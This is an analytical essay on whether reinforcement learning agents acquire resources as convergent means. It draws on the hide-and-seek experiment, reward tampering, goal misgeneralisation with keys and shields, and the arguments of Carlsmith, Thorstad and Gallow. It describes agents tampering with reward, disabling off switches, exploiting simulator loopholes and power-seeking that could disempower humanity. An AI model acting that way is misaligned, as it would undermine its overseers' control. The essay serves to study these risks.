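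Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the argument assumes the agent can interfere with its own feedback, can experiment without risking much reward, has no strong built-in belief that the box is what matters, and can beat humans in a contest for resources. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward, so some agents may have no such goal. Trained agents also may not pursue reward itself, a topic of Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

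A much weaker agent could have a similar incentive. In the toy game with γ at 0.99, circling for the coin forever is worth 32.7. If there is a 1% chance at every step that somebody switches the game off for good, the loop is worth only 16.1. A fence that removed this risk would be worth building if it took no more than 35 steps, even though the agent would earn nothing and still be at risk while building it. Without the coin, an agent five steps from the finish line should spend at most two steps on the same fence, because it will soon be done and has less to lose.

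A loop can therefore give an agent more reason to acquire protection than a task that ends does. If a looping agent built such a fence, the fence would be evidence for the thesis, but the circling would not. Clark and Amodei report nothing like a fence in CoastRunners.

Cohen and Hutter's argument isn't separate evidence for the thesis either. They assume that an agent will gather energy if more energy makes its reward safer, which applies the reasoning behind instrumental convergence to a single goal. Their argument does suggest that researchers should check whether an agent that repeats a reward also gathers resources to make that reward safer.

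The classification should therefore apply to each pair of a behaviour and an item. A single agent can gather some items as means and others because they are rewarded directly, and the same item can switch categories when the designers change the reward.

| Game | Behaviour and item | Does it pay reward? | Does it help to earn later reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Hitting the targets in the lagoon | Yes | No |
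| Apple game with regrowth | Collecting apples | Yes | No, and collecting too many reduces it |
| Apple game with regrowth | Keeping others out of a territory | No | Yes |
| StarCraft II, reward for resources | Collecting minerals | Yes | Yes, by paying for workers |
| StarCraft II, reward for resources | Building workers | No | Yes |
| StarCraft II, reward for winning | Collecting minerals | No | Yes |

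### One agent with one goal

Even a case that meets all three conditions shows only that one agent used something as a means, not that the means is convergent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes convergence precise by asking whether an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue a given thing. The twelve agents in the apple game all had the same final goal, so they count as one case when assessing convergence.

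We can use the illustrative numbers to see how much this matters. The thesis is that agents find and use means, and that widely different goals call for the same means. Suppose the starting belief of 0.5 is the probability that both claims are true. Of the remaining 0.5, suppose 0.25 is the probability that agents find means but each goal calls for different ones, and 0.25 is the probability that agents don't find means at all.

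Suppose that if agents find means to their goals, an agent gathers a useful resource with probability 0.8, whether or not other goals call for the same resource. If agents don't find means, suppose the probability is 0. Averaging over the two possibilities in which the thesis is false then gives 0.4, the figure used earlier for a resource that helps the agent but earns no reward.

| Possibility | Belief before | Probability of the gathering | Belief after |
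|---|---|---|---|
| Agents find means, and different goals call for the same ones | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Agents find means, but each goal calls for different ones | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Agents don't find means | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The belief rises to 0.67 only because the observation rules out the last possibility. Convergent means are twice as likely as goal-specific means both before and after the observation. The same observation from a second agent with the same goal would have a probability of 0.8 in both remaining cases, so the belief would stay at 0.67, and it would be a mistake to double the odds again.

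A single case is weak evidence about other goals because researchers did not pick the goal at random. Designers put wood and gold into strategy games for players to use, and researchers who want to study competition for resources choose games in which resources matter. To get beyond 0.67, researchers have to give an agent a different goal and see whether it still gathers the same things.

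## The case that game agents already show convergent acquisition

In 2019 OpenAI published an experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek. The two sides had opposite goals, but both learned to take control of the same boxes and ramps, although touching them earned no reward. People often have this experiment in mind when they claim that reinforcement learning agents have already gained options by acquiring and protecting resources.

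Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the claim as part of a longer argument about advanced AI. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers. In hide-and-seek he sees "rudimentary AI systems 'discovering' the usefulness of e.g. resource acquisition already". How the agents used the boxes and ramps could greatly affect their reward, so both sides had an incentive to control these objects and learned to do so. He likewise expects a real-world AI system that plans well enough to seek money, energy or computing power if these would help it reach its objectives.

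Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Their theorem is about optimal policies, so it can't establish what agents learn in training. The hide-and-seek experiment provides evidence of that.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo and colleagues, 2022) defends the thesis without relying on this game. It lists acquiring tools and resources among the subgoals that would help with many final goals, and supports this with theorems, a theoretical model of agents that disable their off switches, and results from language models. One of those results comes from text-based social games, in which language models trained to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. Whether the models sought power as a means depends on what those games rewarded.

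### The hide-and-seek experiment

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

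Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers couldn't move and nobody received any reward. After that, the hiders received 1 per step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other rule was a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area, a square with sides of 18 metres.

The agents learned by self-play, competing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to use the preparation phase to push boxes together or against walls and lock them, forming a closed fort. After another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them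 there before building the fort.

After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the fort. Baker and colleagues had expected the previous stage to be the last. Surfing worked because an agent standing on a box could hold it and still push itself along, taking the box with it. The hiders then learned to lock all the unused boxes before building their fort. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more, so larger teams locked fewer boxes per hider.

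The agents needed a lot of training and variety to reach the later stages. With much smaller batches of training data, they never reached the stage of locking ramps. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, the agents went through four stages instead of six, or only two if each team had a single agent. In some of the two-stage games, the hider ran away carrying a box as a shield.

### Boxes as means and ramps as denial

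None of this was a reward loop, because grabbing, holding and locking objects earned no reward. The boxes were valuable because they made later reward possible. The agents trained with a discount factor γ of 0.998. Discounted to the start of the game, staying hidden for all 144 rewarded steps is worth about 103 and being visible throughout is worth about −103, and a fort can determine which of these happens.

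The hiders also gave up no reward by building the fort, since they received none during the preparation phase whatever they did. Carlsmith argues that how much power people seek depends on how easily they can get it. Most people won't devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, which is closer to the hiders' situation with the boxes.

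The ramps differ from the key in the toy game, which the agent can use to open a door. A hider has no direct use for a ramp, which is worth taking only because the seekers would otherwise use it to get into the fort. This is denial, which means controlling something so that an opponent can't use it. "Gaining options" describes it poorly, because it removes an option from the seekers without giving the hiders anything new to do. Carlsmith notes that competing agents have an incentive to control things their opponents would find useful, and that the same could apply to conflicts between humans and AI systems.

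There is fairly good evidence that the hiders took the ramps for this reason. They learned to lock the ramps soon after the seekers learned to climb, and to lock spare boxes after the seekers learned to surf. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler world in which ramps couldn't be locked. There the hiders instead kept the ramp from the seekers by dragging it into their room and blocking the doorways with boxes.

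A sharper test would start a game with both ramps already locked by the hiders' team. Hiders that locked ramps only to stop the seekers from climbing should then go straight to the boxes. Baker and colleagues don't report this test, but they did try trained agents in games with three or four ramps instead of two. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, which suggests the hiders had learned more than a fixed routine for two ramps.

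### Two goals that mirror each other

In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, agents with opposite goals have to seek control of the same objects whenever those objects matter. The fact that these agents did so is therefore less impressive than it may seem.

Let h be the total reward the hiders can expect if they control a ramp, and s the total they can expect if the seekers control it. Control of the ramp is then worth h − s to the hiders. The seekers' rewards are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so they can expect −s if they control the ramp and −h if the hiders do. Control is therefore worth this much to the seekers:

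−s − (−h) = h − s

For example, if h is 60 and s is −20, control is worth 80 to each side. The two incentives are always equal, apart from small effects of the penalty for leaving the play area.

The hiders' goal isn't an independent test of convergence, because if controlling the ramp helps the seekers, it also helps the hiders, whether or not resources are useful for most goals. Seeing both sides compete for a ramp is therefore no better evidence for convergence than seeing two agents with the same goal gather it.

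A single policy played both hiders and seekers, with its observations indicating which role it had, so something learned about boxes as a hider could carry over to playing as a seeker. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own policy, the agents still went through all six stages, although they needed more training.

### The same boxes with other rewards

Goals that aren't mirror images of each other make a better test, and the appendix to the hide-and-seek paper includes several. In one variant, the hiders could also eat from five food pellets near the middle of the play area. Each pellet could give a reward of 1 per step, but only while all the hiders were out of sight. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food. Staying next to the pellets and eating repeatedly was a reward loop, and the boxes were now a means to eating as well as hiding. The amount the hiders ate rose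 when they learned to build forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to keep the ramps from them.

In another variant, a pellet disappeared when a hider ate it and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The agents didn't take as much territory as they could, either because a larger fort wasn't worth the effort or because they never discovered how to build one.

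A third variant had no reward for hiding. For each of 50 pellets the seekers collected, they received a reward of 3 and the hiders lost 3. During the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as possible.

Protecting food is a different goal from staying out of sight, so this variant is some evidence that the boxes were useful for more than one purpose. But in both games, the boxes helped by blocking an opponent.

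Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a similar world with a curiosity reward instead of the hide-and-seek reward. They counted how often an agent had been in each situation and gave it a reward of 0.1 divided by the square root of that count, so the reward was 0.1 the first time and 0.01 the hundredth time. When they counted only box positions, the agents moved the boxes a lot. These agents were rewarded directly for moving a box to a new place, so this wasn't acquisition as a means, although on screen it might look like a hider's behavior.

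When the count also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, the agents moved the boxes much less, probably because almost any small movement then produced a new situation and pushing boxes had little advantage. Another curiosity method, which rewards an agent for observations that a neural network can't yet predict well, did only slightly better than counting everything.

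| What the reward paid for | What the agents did with the boxes | Were the boxes a means? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, or finding the hiders | Built forts, locked spare boxes, surfed | Yes |
| Hiding and eating food | Built forts around the food | Yes |
| Protecting food, or collecting it | Trapped the seekers in a corner | Yes |
| New positions of boxes | Moved them often | No, moving them paid directly |
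| New situations of any kind | Moved them much less | Little sign of it |

Baker and colleagues made the comparison to show that competition leads to complex behaviour without researchers having to choose which details of the world count as interesting. It matters to the convergence thesis mainly because some goals gave agents little reason to use the boxes. The comparison is rough because it measures how far agents moved the boxes, not whether they tried to keep control of them.

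### Tool use or power-seeking

Baker and colleagues describe their results as a "proof of concept" that competition between agents can produce behaviour relevant to humans, such as tool use. They write about strategies and counter-strategies, not power-seeking. They point out that researchers in earlier experiments rewarded agents for using tools, whereas in theirs the incentive came from competition between the agents. They also acknowledge that this world allows a limited range of strategies and that agents probably won't get past the six already found.

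Baker and colleagues tested how well the agents' skills carried over to five new tasks. After further training, the hide-and-seek agents did better on three of them than agents that started from scratch or from curiosity training. But they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch on the task closest to building a fort, which was building a shelter around a cylinder. Agents taken from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills had become entangled and were hard to reuse. The tests measured how quickly agents learned, so they don't show whether the agents would still gather boxes for a new goal. But they suggest that what the agents had learned about boxes was fairly specific to hide-and-seek.

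*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the experiment as a case of agents exploiting loopholes. In early versions, the play area had no boundaries, and the hiders learned to run away forever. They started building forts only after the researchers prevented this. Box surfing was another loophole, since it relied on a flaw in how the simulator handled movement. But agents can exploit a loophole and gather resources as a means at the same time, as the seekers did when they fetched a box to surf on.

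Carlsmith draws cautious conclusions from the game. He says it's unclear how much planning these agents did, and that the researchers weren't trying to discourage them from seeking resources. If anything, the set-up seems to have tested whether tool use would emerge. He defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways the designers didn't intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. Hiders that build forts to stay hidden illustrate the incentive he describes but don't meet this definition. He needs further arguments to get from that incentive to AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes.

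In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) applies the same definition to the wider evidence and finds the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak. Reinforcement learning agents had shown some power-seeking in toy environments, but as of 2023 Hadshar found no convincing examples of AI systems doing so in the real world. One explanation Hadshar offers is that those systems weren't yet capable or goal-directed enough.

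### Later versions of the game

Other researchers have since used the same game. *AutoDIME* (2022) used the simpler world to study how to design training environments automatically. Its agents went through the same four phases, ending with hiders who dragged ramps inside their barricades. *SRL* (2023) used the full version to test a system for training agents on more than ten thousand processor cores, and describes the same progression from shelters to ramps to locked ramps. These repetitions make it less likely that the original result was a fluke. But the agents had the same goals, so the repetitions provide almost no evidence about whether the same objects would be useful for other goals.

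*AgentGarten* (2026) changed the kind of agent instead. It had a pretrained AI model play a version of the game with one hider and one seeker. The model saw only first-person images and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, the hider and the seeker each reviewed what had happened and wrote down lessons for the next round. Hiders were building shelters from movable panels by round 4 (about 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (about 50 games). In the original experiment, these behaviors appeared after 25 million and 100 million games.

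*AgentGarten* warns against reading these numbers as a direct comparison of learning speed. OpenAI's agents started with random networks and had to discover everything about their world, while the 2026 model already knew about objects, tools and geometry. Its main difficulty was turning this knowledge into movements that worked. One seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

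The result fits Carlsmith's expectation that more sophisticated systems will also use resources when doing so helps them reach their objectives. It is weaker evidence that agents discover this for themselves, because the model could have learned what ramps and barricades are for before it played its first game.

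## The case that the rules of the game explain the gathering

The designer of a strategy game puts wood in the game and decides how much of it a barracks requires, how many soldiers a barracks can train and how many soldiers it takes to beat an opponent. Winners gather wood because of these choices, and anyone with enough patience could work that out from the rules without training an agent.

On the sceptical view, an agent that gathers wood on the way to winning such a game shows that its training worked and that the game favours gathering. It shows little about agents in general, because the game's designers chose the rules so that players would have something to gather.

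The way people choose games makes the problem worse. Suppose gathering helped in only one in ten possible worlds. Designers would still mostly publish games in which it helped, since players soon tire of collecting things that do nothing, and researchers would pick their test games from those. A hundred agents trained on a hundred of those games might all gather, whether gathering helped in one in ten possible worlds or nine in ten.

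The argument can go too far, though, because rules explain every means, including the ones people use. People earn money, for example, because shops accept it. The convergence thesis is itself a claim about what follows from an agent's goal and the way its world works, so a sceptic can't dismiss a case of gathering just because it follows from a goal and some rules. A better objection is that someone chose these particular rules to make gathering worthwhile, which isn't true of the rules of the real world.

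### A prize for a surprising example

The guess that two StarCraft agents would fight over the map came from a participant in an online discussion, which began when someone offered $100 for a real example of instrumental convergence. The example had to be surprising, natural and reproducible. The person making the offer had worked out a mathematical trade-off between succeeding at a task and using up resources, and wanted to test it on the example.

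"Natural" meant that nobody had built the example to show instrumental convergence. The person offering the prize could have written a small grid world, but thought it wouldn't impress an outsider. This condition rules out work like *Toy model*, an online post about two agents that push boxes. Agent A wants exactly one box pushed onto a marked square, and agent B earns a reward for every box. If B is rational enough and A is limited, B runs A over and pushes the boxes in one by one. The post then gives B other goals, including the exact opposite one, because a demonstration of convergence needs different agents to reach the same conclusion. That is the right kind of comparison, but because one person chose the boxes, the square and the goals, the model can only show how convergence might happen, not how common it is.

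The requirement that the behavior be surprising caused more argument. The person offering the prize wanted cases in which an agent seized power even though it could have done its task correctly without doing so. The model case was an AI system that is asked to duplicate a strawberry and takes over the world to do more research on strawberries. Conquest in *Civilization IV*, a strategy game in which each player builds an empire, was the standard example of what would not count, because an agent that is told to win that game and takes over the world has done what it was asked.

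Other participants objected that duplicating a strawberry would take plenty of resources too. The person offering the prize agreed, but said that a well-behaved system would keep to a budget or reply that it couldn't do the job. Another participant pointed out that this request was for something much narrower than instrumental convergence, which covers ordinary gathering as well as taking over the world.

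Participants also disagreed about whether conquest is the goal in *Civilization*. Players can win in other ways, such as by launching a spaceship. If an agent conquers its neighbours for their land and then wins with a spaceship, it has used the land as a means, although the rules left it other ways to win. That would be better evidence of gathering resources as a means than a win by eliminating every rival, where conquest is the victory itself, although both might look like conquest on screen.

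One participant doubted that any example could stay surprising for long. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, the player explores rooms full of traps and needs keys to open doors. People may well be surprised to hear that an AI system that learned to raise its score now collects keys that will be useful later. They would expect this if they also knew that the system builds a model of the game, explores the options in that model and earns a reward for raising the score.

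Go-Explore, a system known for its high scores on this game, shows how much such details can matter. According to Scientific American, it saves promising states, returns to them and explores from there. Irpan (2018) notes that its advertised result of 2,000,000 points relied on a lot of built-in knowledge about the game, including the number of keys held. If a system records a room reached with a key as a different state from the same room reached without one, picking up a key gives it a new state to explore from before it has opened any door. The game also awards points for picking up a key, so the key is a mixed case, like minerals for an agent rewarded for collecting them.

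But an observation can be unsurprising and still be evidence. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the minute, and the eclipse still supports the theory behind the prediction. Another participant defended the *Civilization* example in a similar way, arguing that a theory should first pass its central tests, which are usually the unsurprising ones, and that instrumental convergence is commonplace.

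Bayes' rule supports this reply up to a point. Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.95 if a theory is true and 0.5 if it is false, and that belief in the theory starts at 0.5. The observation's overall probability is then about 0.73, so seeing it is no great surprise, but it still raises belief to about 0.66. Not seeing it would lower belief to about 0.09. Such a test is worth running early because a failure would count heavily against the theory.

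But the reply doesn't make gold in *Civilization* a good test. If nobody can win without gold, gathering it is like gathering the necessary wood that raised belief only to 0.52, however surprising an observer finds it. (Participants also suggested the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, but the prize went to a modified chess engine.)

### From useful to catastrophic

The strawberry and the gold are evidence for different claims, which Thorstad separates as three versions of the thesis:

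1. Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The second version is harder to establish than the first because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, out of concern for other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The third version adds a claim about degree. Most people want a monthly salary, few would rob a bank for more, and hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity. Thorstad argues that most people find the prospect of such control unappealing,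 so their reluctance doesn't come only from expecting to fail.

Each game result supports Goal Realization for one goal, as when territory helped agents that were rewarded for apples. To support it across a wide range of situations, the evidence would also have to include worlds that nobody had built around resources.

The games offer more evidence about Goal Pursuit than the sceptic allows, because an agent may not learn to use a resource even when the rules make it useful. The agents in the apple game stripped the map of apples for hundreds of games before they learned to drive each other off. A person could have worked out from the rules that territory was valuable, but not whether agents trained this way would learn that.

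Still, game agents are an easy case, because an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing like Thorstad's reasons for leaving the bank alone. Once it has learned that a resource helps it win, it will hold back only if gathering the resource would lower its chances of winning. An agent with several goals might know that the resource would help and still not take it.

No game result reaches Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Even an agent that wipes out every rival in a conquest game is doing what the designers asked, and no human loses any power. Games also limit how much an agent can gather, since maps have edges and matches end.

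Thorstad raises a related worry about the theorem by Turner and colleagues. In one of their examples, an agent can enter the left room, enter the right room or let itself be shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state it can never leave. Most ways of assigning rewards to the states make entering a room better, because a room gives the agent more states to choose from.

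Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there, so the result again depends on how someone laid out the states. A defender could reply that any sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that counting states is a good way to predict what agents will do.

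### Goals chosen at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. (The paper is a later version of the draft that found no general bias towards acquiring resources.) Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the milk.

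Gallow then asks what an agent would choose if its desires were random. Each possible outcome gets a number for how much the agent wants it. The numbers are independent and have the same expected value. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are.

With three or more actions, some become more likely choices than others. An agent judges an action by averaging how much it wants each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability. If the wants follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the action leads to its outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the standard deviation of that average is

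σ√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

The spread is σ for an action with one certain outcome, about 0.71σ for a coin flip between two outcomes, and 0.5σ for four equally likely outcomes. Actions with a wider spread are more often the best available (and more often the worst), so the agent tends to choose actions with more certain outcomes.

The lean can be slight. In Gallow's illustration, the agent picks three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that if the agent can care about what it does as well as what comes of it, each of n available actions has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25% for three actions and 12.5% for four. So random desires never make any choice certain. Gallow compares this to asking a person for a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but it is still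 very unlikely.

A bias that matters more for resources appears when choices come in sequence. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when it takes one. If it refuses the first four, it has to take the last. If its desires are random, it has a one in five chance of wanting the first prize most, so it has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day.

This bias towards having more choices later can favour a dangerous option over a safe one. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. Other things being equal, an agent that has random desires, plans ahead and sticks to its plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

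One online commenter objected that the even odds between two actions come from a model in which an agent can't put itself in a better position for later. The objection to that result is fair, since a means is useful only because it improves an agent's later position. It applies less to the prize game, where waiting does improve that position. But the agent gives up nothing by waiting in that game, whereas it usually has to give something up to gather resources.

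An online article on instrumental convergence makes a stronger case for gathering. It compares the real world to an extremely complicated game in which a highly capable player must first choose between "Gather more resources later" and "Never gather any more resources later". The first is probably the better move, even if nobody can predict the player's later moves. Gallow's bias towards keeping choices open also favours the first move, because a player who picks it can still decide not to gather. But this only supports keeping the option to gather. Whether the player uses it depends on what the player wants and what it would have to give up to do so.

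### When a resource is optional

The rules explain gathering most completely when nobody can win without it. To see how well they explain gathering beyond that minimum, suppose a player needs two pieces of wood to build a bridge to the enemy's castle. A third and a fourth piece make the bridge stronger, and a fifth does nothing. The numbers below are made up, and the last column assumes that fetching each piece gives the enemy time to prepare, which lowers the chance of winning by 0.10, though never below zero.

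| Pieces of wood | Best chance of winning | Gain from the last piece | Best chance if each piece costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 |

The first two pieces are necessary, so every agent that wins will have gathered them.

The third and fourth pieces are optional when wood is free, because a player can win without them but wins more often with them. An agent that gathers them has found a means that the rules allow but don't require. This is evidence for Goal Pursuit, though only for one goal. Researchers could check that the extra wood is optional by training a second agent that can't carry more than two pieces. If it wins less often than the first, the extra wood probably helps. If it wins just as often, the first agent's extra wood needs another explanation.

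If taking a surplus fifth piece of wood doesn't make winning harder, a reward for winning gives the agent no reason to take it or leave it, so training may never correct an agent that takes it. The agent might also be guarding against losing a piece, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Or training might have given it a habit of collecting, as with an agent that gathered keys and ignored the chests they opened, a kind of error that Thorstad thinks more capable systems are less likely to make. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers could train the agent on games where it can lose wood and games where it can't, with a signal at the start of each game showing which kind it is. If the agent takes the fifth piece only when it could lose one, it is guarding against loss.

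Whether an agent gathers more than it needs is evidence of how far it will go, which matters for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent that stops at four pieces of wood when it could freely gather more is a small counterexample to the idea that agents gather without limit. An agent that fills the map with wood has gathered more than winning requires, which is closer to the strawberry case, but researchers would still need to know why it did so before treating the wood as a means.

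The predictions are sharper when each piece of wood taken lowers the chance of winning. The best player takes four pieces if the penalty per piece is 0.02, three if it is 0.10, and two if it is 0.20. An agent that has trained with many different penalties and adjusts correctly to a new one is treating the wood as a means to winning, while an agent that takes four pieces whatever the penalty is not, even if it wins most of its games.

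This kind of drawback only lowers the agent's chance of winning, so it still leaves out Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank. Researchers could add a second goal that gathering harms, such as leaving enough wood for a neighbour, and measure how much of that goal the agent gives up. But they would also have to set the reward for each goal, and those rewards would determine the best trade-off.

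The sceptic is therefore right that the rules and the reward together determine the best policy, even when gathering wood is optional or has a downside. But the table covers only one way of winning. The same rules would give a different table if the agent were rewarded for exploring the map or keeping a village alive, and Goal Realization is a claim about how many of those tables would also favour gathering wood.

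## The case that training turns means into ends

The rules and the reward determine how much wood the best player would take. A trained agent may take a different amount, because training shapes its behaviour only in the situations the agent meets.

A reward function separates rewarded items from means exactly, since picking up a key either earns reward or doesn't. A trained agent doesn't store this distinction as a list. It has a policy and, in many designs, a network that estimates value, and in either of them a key can come to count for as much as a rewarded item. On this view, an agent can start out gathering an item as a means and end up gathering it for its own sake. This can happen even when designers reward exactly what they want. It can also happen because the reward function itself starts to reward the means.

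### How a key gains value

Value estimates spread backwards from a reward, as they did from the prize behind the locked door. Suppose an agent picks up a key, walks two steps to a chest and opens it for a reward of 1. If all its estimates start at zero and each update closes half the gap, they develop like this with γ at 0.9:

| After run | Key just picked up | One step from the chest | In front of the chest |
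|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

For example, the 0.23 in the second run is half of 0.9 × 0.50, the discounted estimate for the next state. The increase reaches the key in the third run.

These estimates are correct, and the key is still only a means. An agent with a separate estimate for every situation could also learn that a key is worth nothing in a maze without chests. Agents that play from images can't store that many estimates, so they use a neural network, which tends to give similar estimates for similar images. If every key in training led to a chest, a network that responds to keys but not chests predicts reward as well as one that responds to both.

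Training changes the policy in a similar way. In a common design called actor-critic, one part of the agent, the critic, estimates value, and another, the actor, chooses actions. When a step towards a key turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes such steps more likely. After thousands of mazes, the actor may head for any key in sight.

More training in mazes with useless keys could reverse this, since the estimates would fall the same way they rose. But researchers usually stop training before they test an agent. The policy is then fixed, so the agent can keep fetching useless keys indefinitely.

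### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a maze game. The agent adds every key it touches to an inventory. If it has a key when it reaches a chest, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns a reward. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

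In the training mazes, keys are scarcer than chests. With 3 keys and 6 chests, for example, the agent can open 3 chests, and every key is worth fetching. With 6 keys and 3 chests, it can still open only 3 chests, so 3 of the keys are useless.

The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and left chests unopened. Its average reward was much lower than in training.

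How much reward an agent loses by collecting surplus keys depends on what it does afterwards. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a detour of 50 steps lowers the discounted reward from a chest by only about 5%. An agent that fetches every key and then opens every chest therefore loses little, but one that stays stuck at its inventory gets no reward from the remaining chests.

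Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. They say it learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. They suggest this is partly because the agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, so keys give it more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selects for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

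*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version of the game that helps show why the training mazes didn't prevent this. It compares the true goal, which rewards only chests, with a substitute that also rewards keys. Suppose each item gives a reward of 1. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing the substitute can earn 6, half of it from chests, so it still has good reason to open them. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, it can earn 13, 10 of it from keys, and it will usually make long detours for keys before reaching the chests.

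It is less clear that keys became a goal in any strong sense. The agent might have learned a fixed order, keys first and chests afterwards. It already had the keys in the inventory it tried to reach, so those attempts look more like a response to the sight of a key than a plan to own more keys. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain what their agents did, and say they only need a plausible goal to exist.

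They also offer a more formal test of whether a path through a grid looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed set of responses to what is nearby. They tried it on paths they had constructed themselves. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal explained the paths that headed for the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in the environment with keys and chests the evidence for a goal comes from watching the agent.

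An agent also doesn't necessarily pursue whatever its value estimates favour. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, the critic gave the highest estimates to positions next to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. High estimates for keys can therefore explain how training strengthened key-collecting, but they don't show what the finished policy seeks.

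### Shields after the monsters have gone

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with shields instead of keys. Their agent moves around a grid, where it gets a reward of 1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. Shields give no reward, but if a monster hits an agent that has one, the shield and the monster both disappear.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then had it play games of 200 steps. In the longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which made further shields useless, but it kept collecting shields instead of apples. On average over 100 games, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games.

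The shields hadn't fully replaced the apples. The agent's behaviour lay somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. Training on games of 100 steps was enough to remove the problem. Agents trained this way behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps. Once the monsters had gone, these agents picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

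### Whether broader training prevents it

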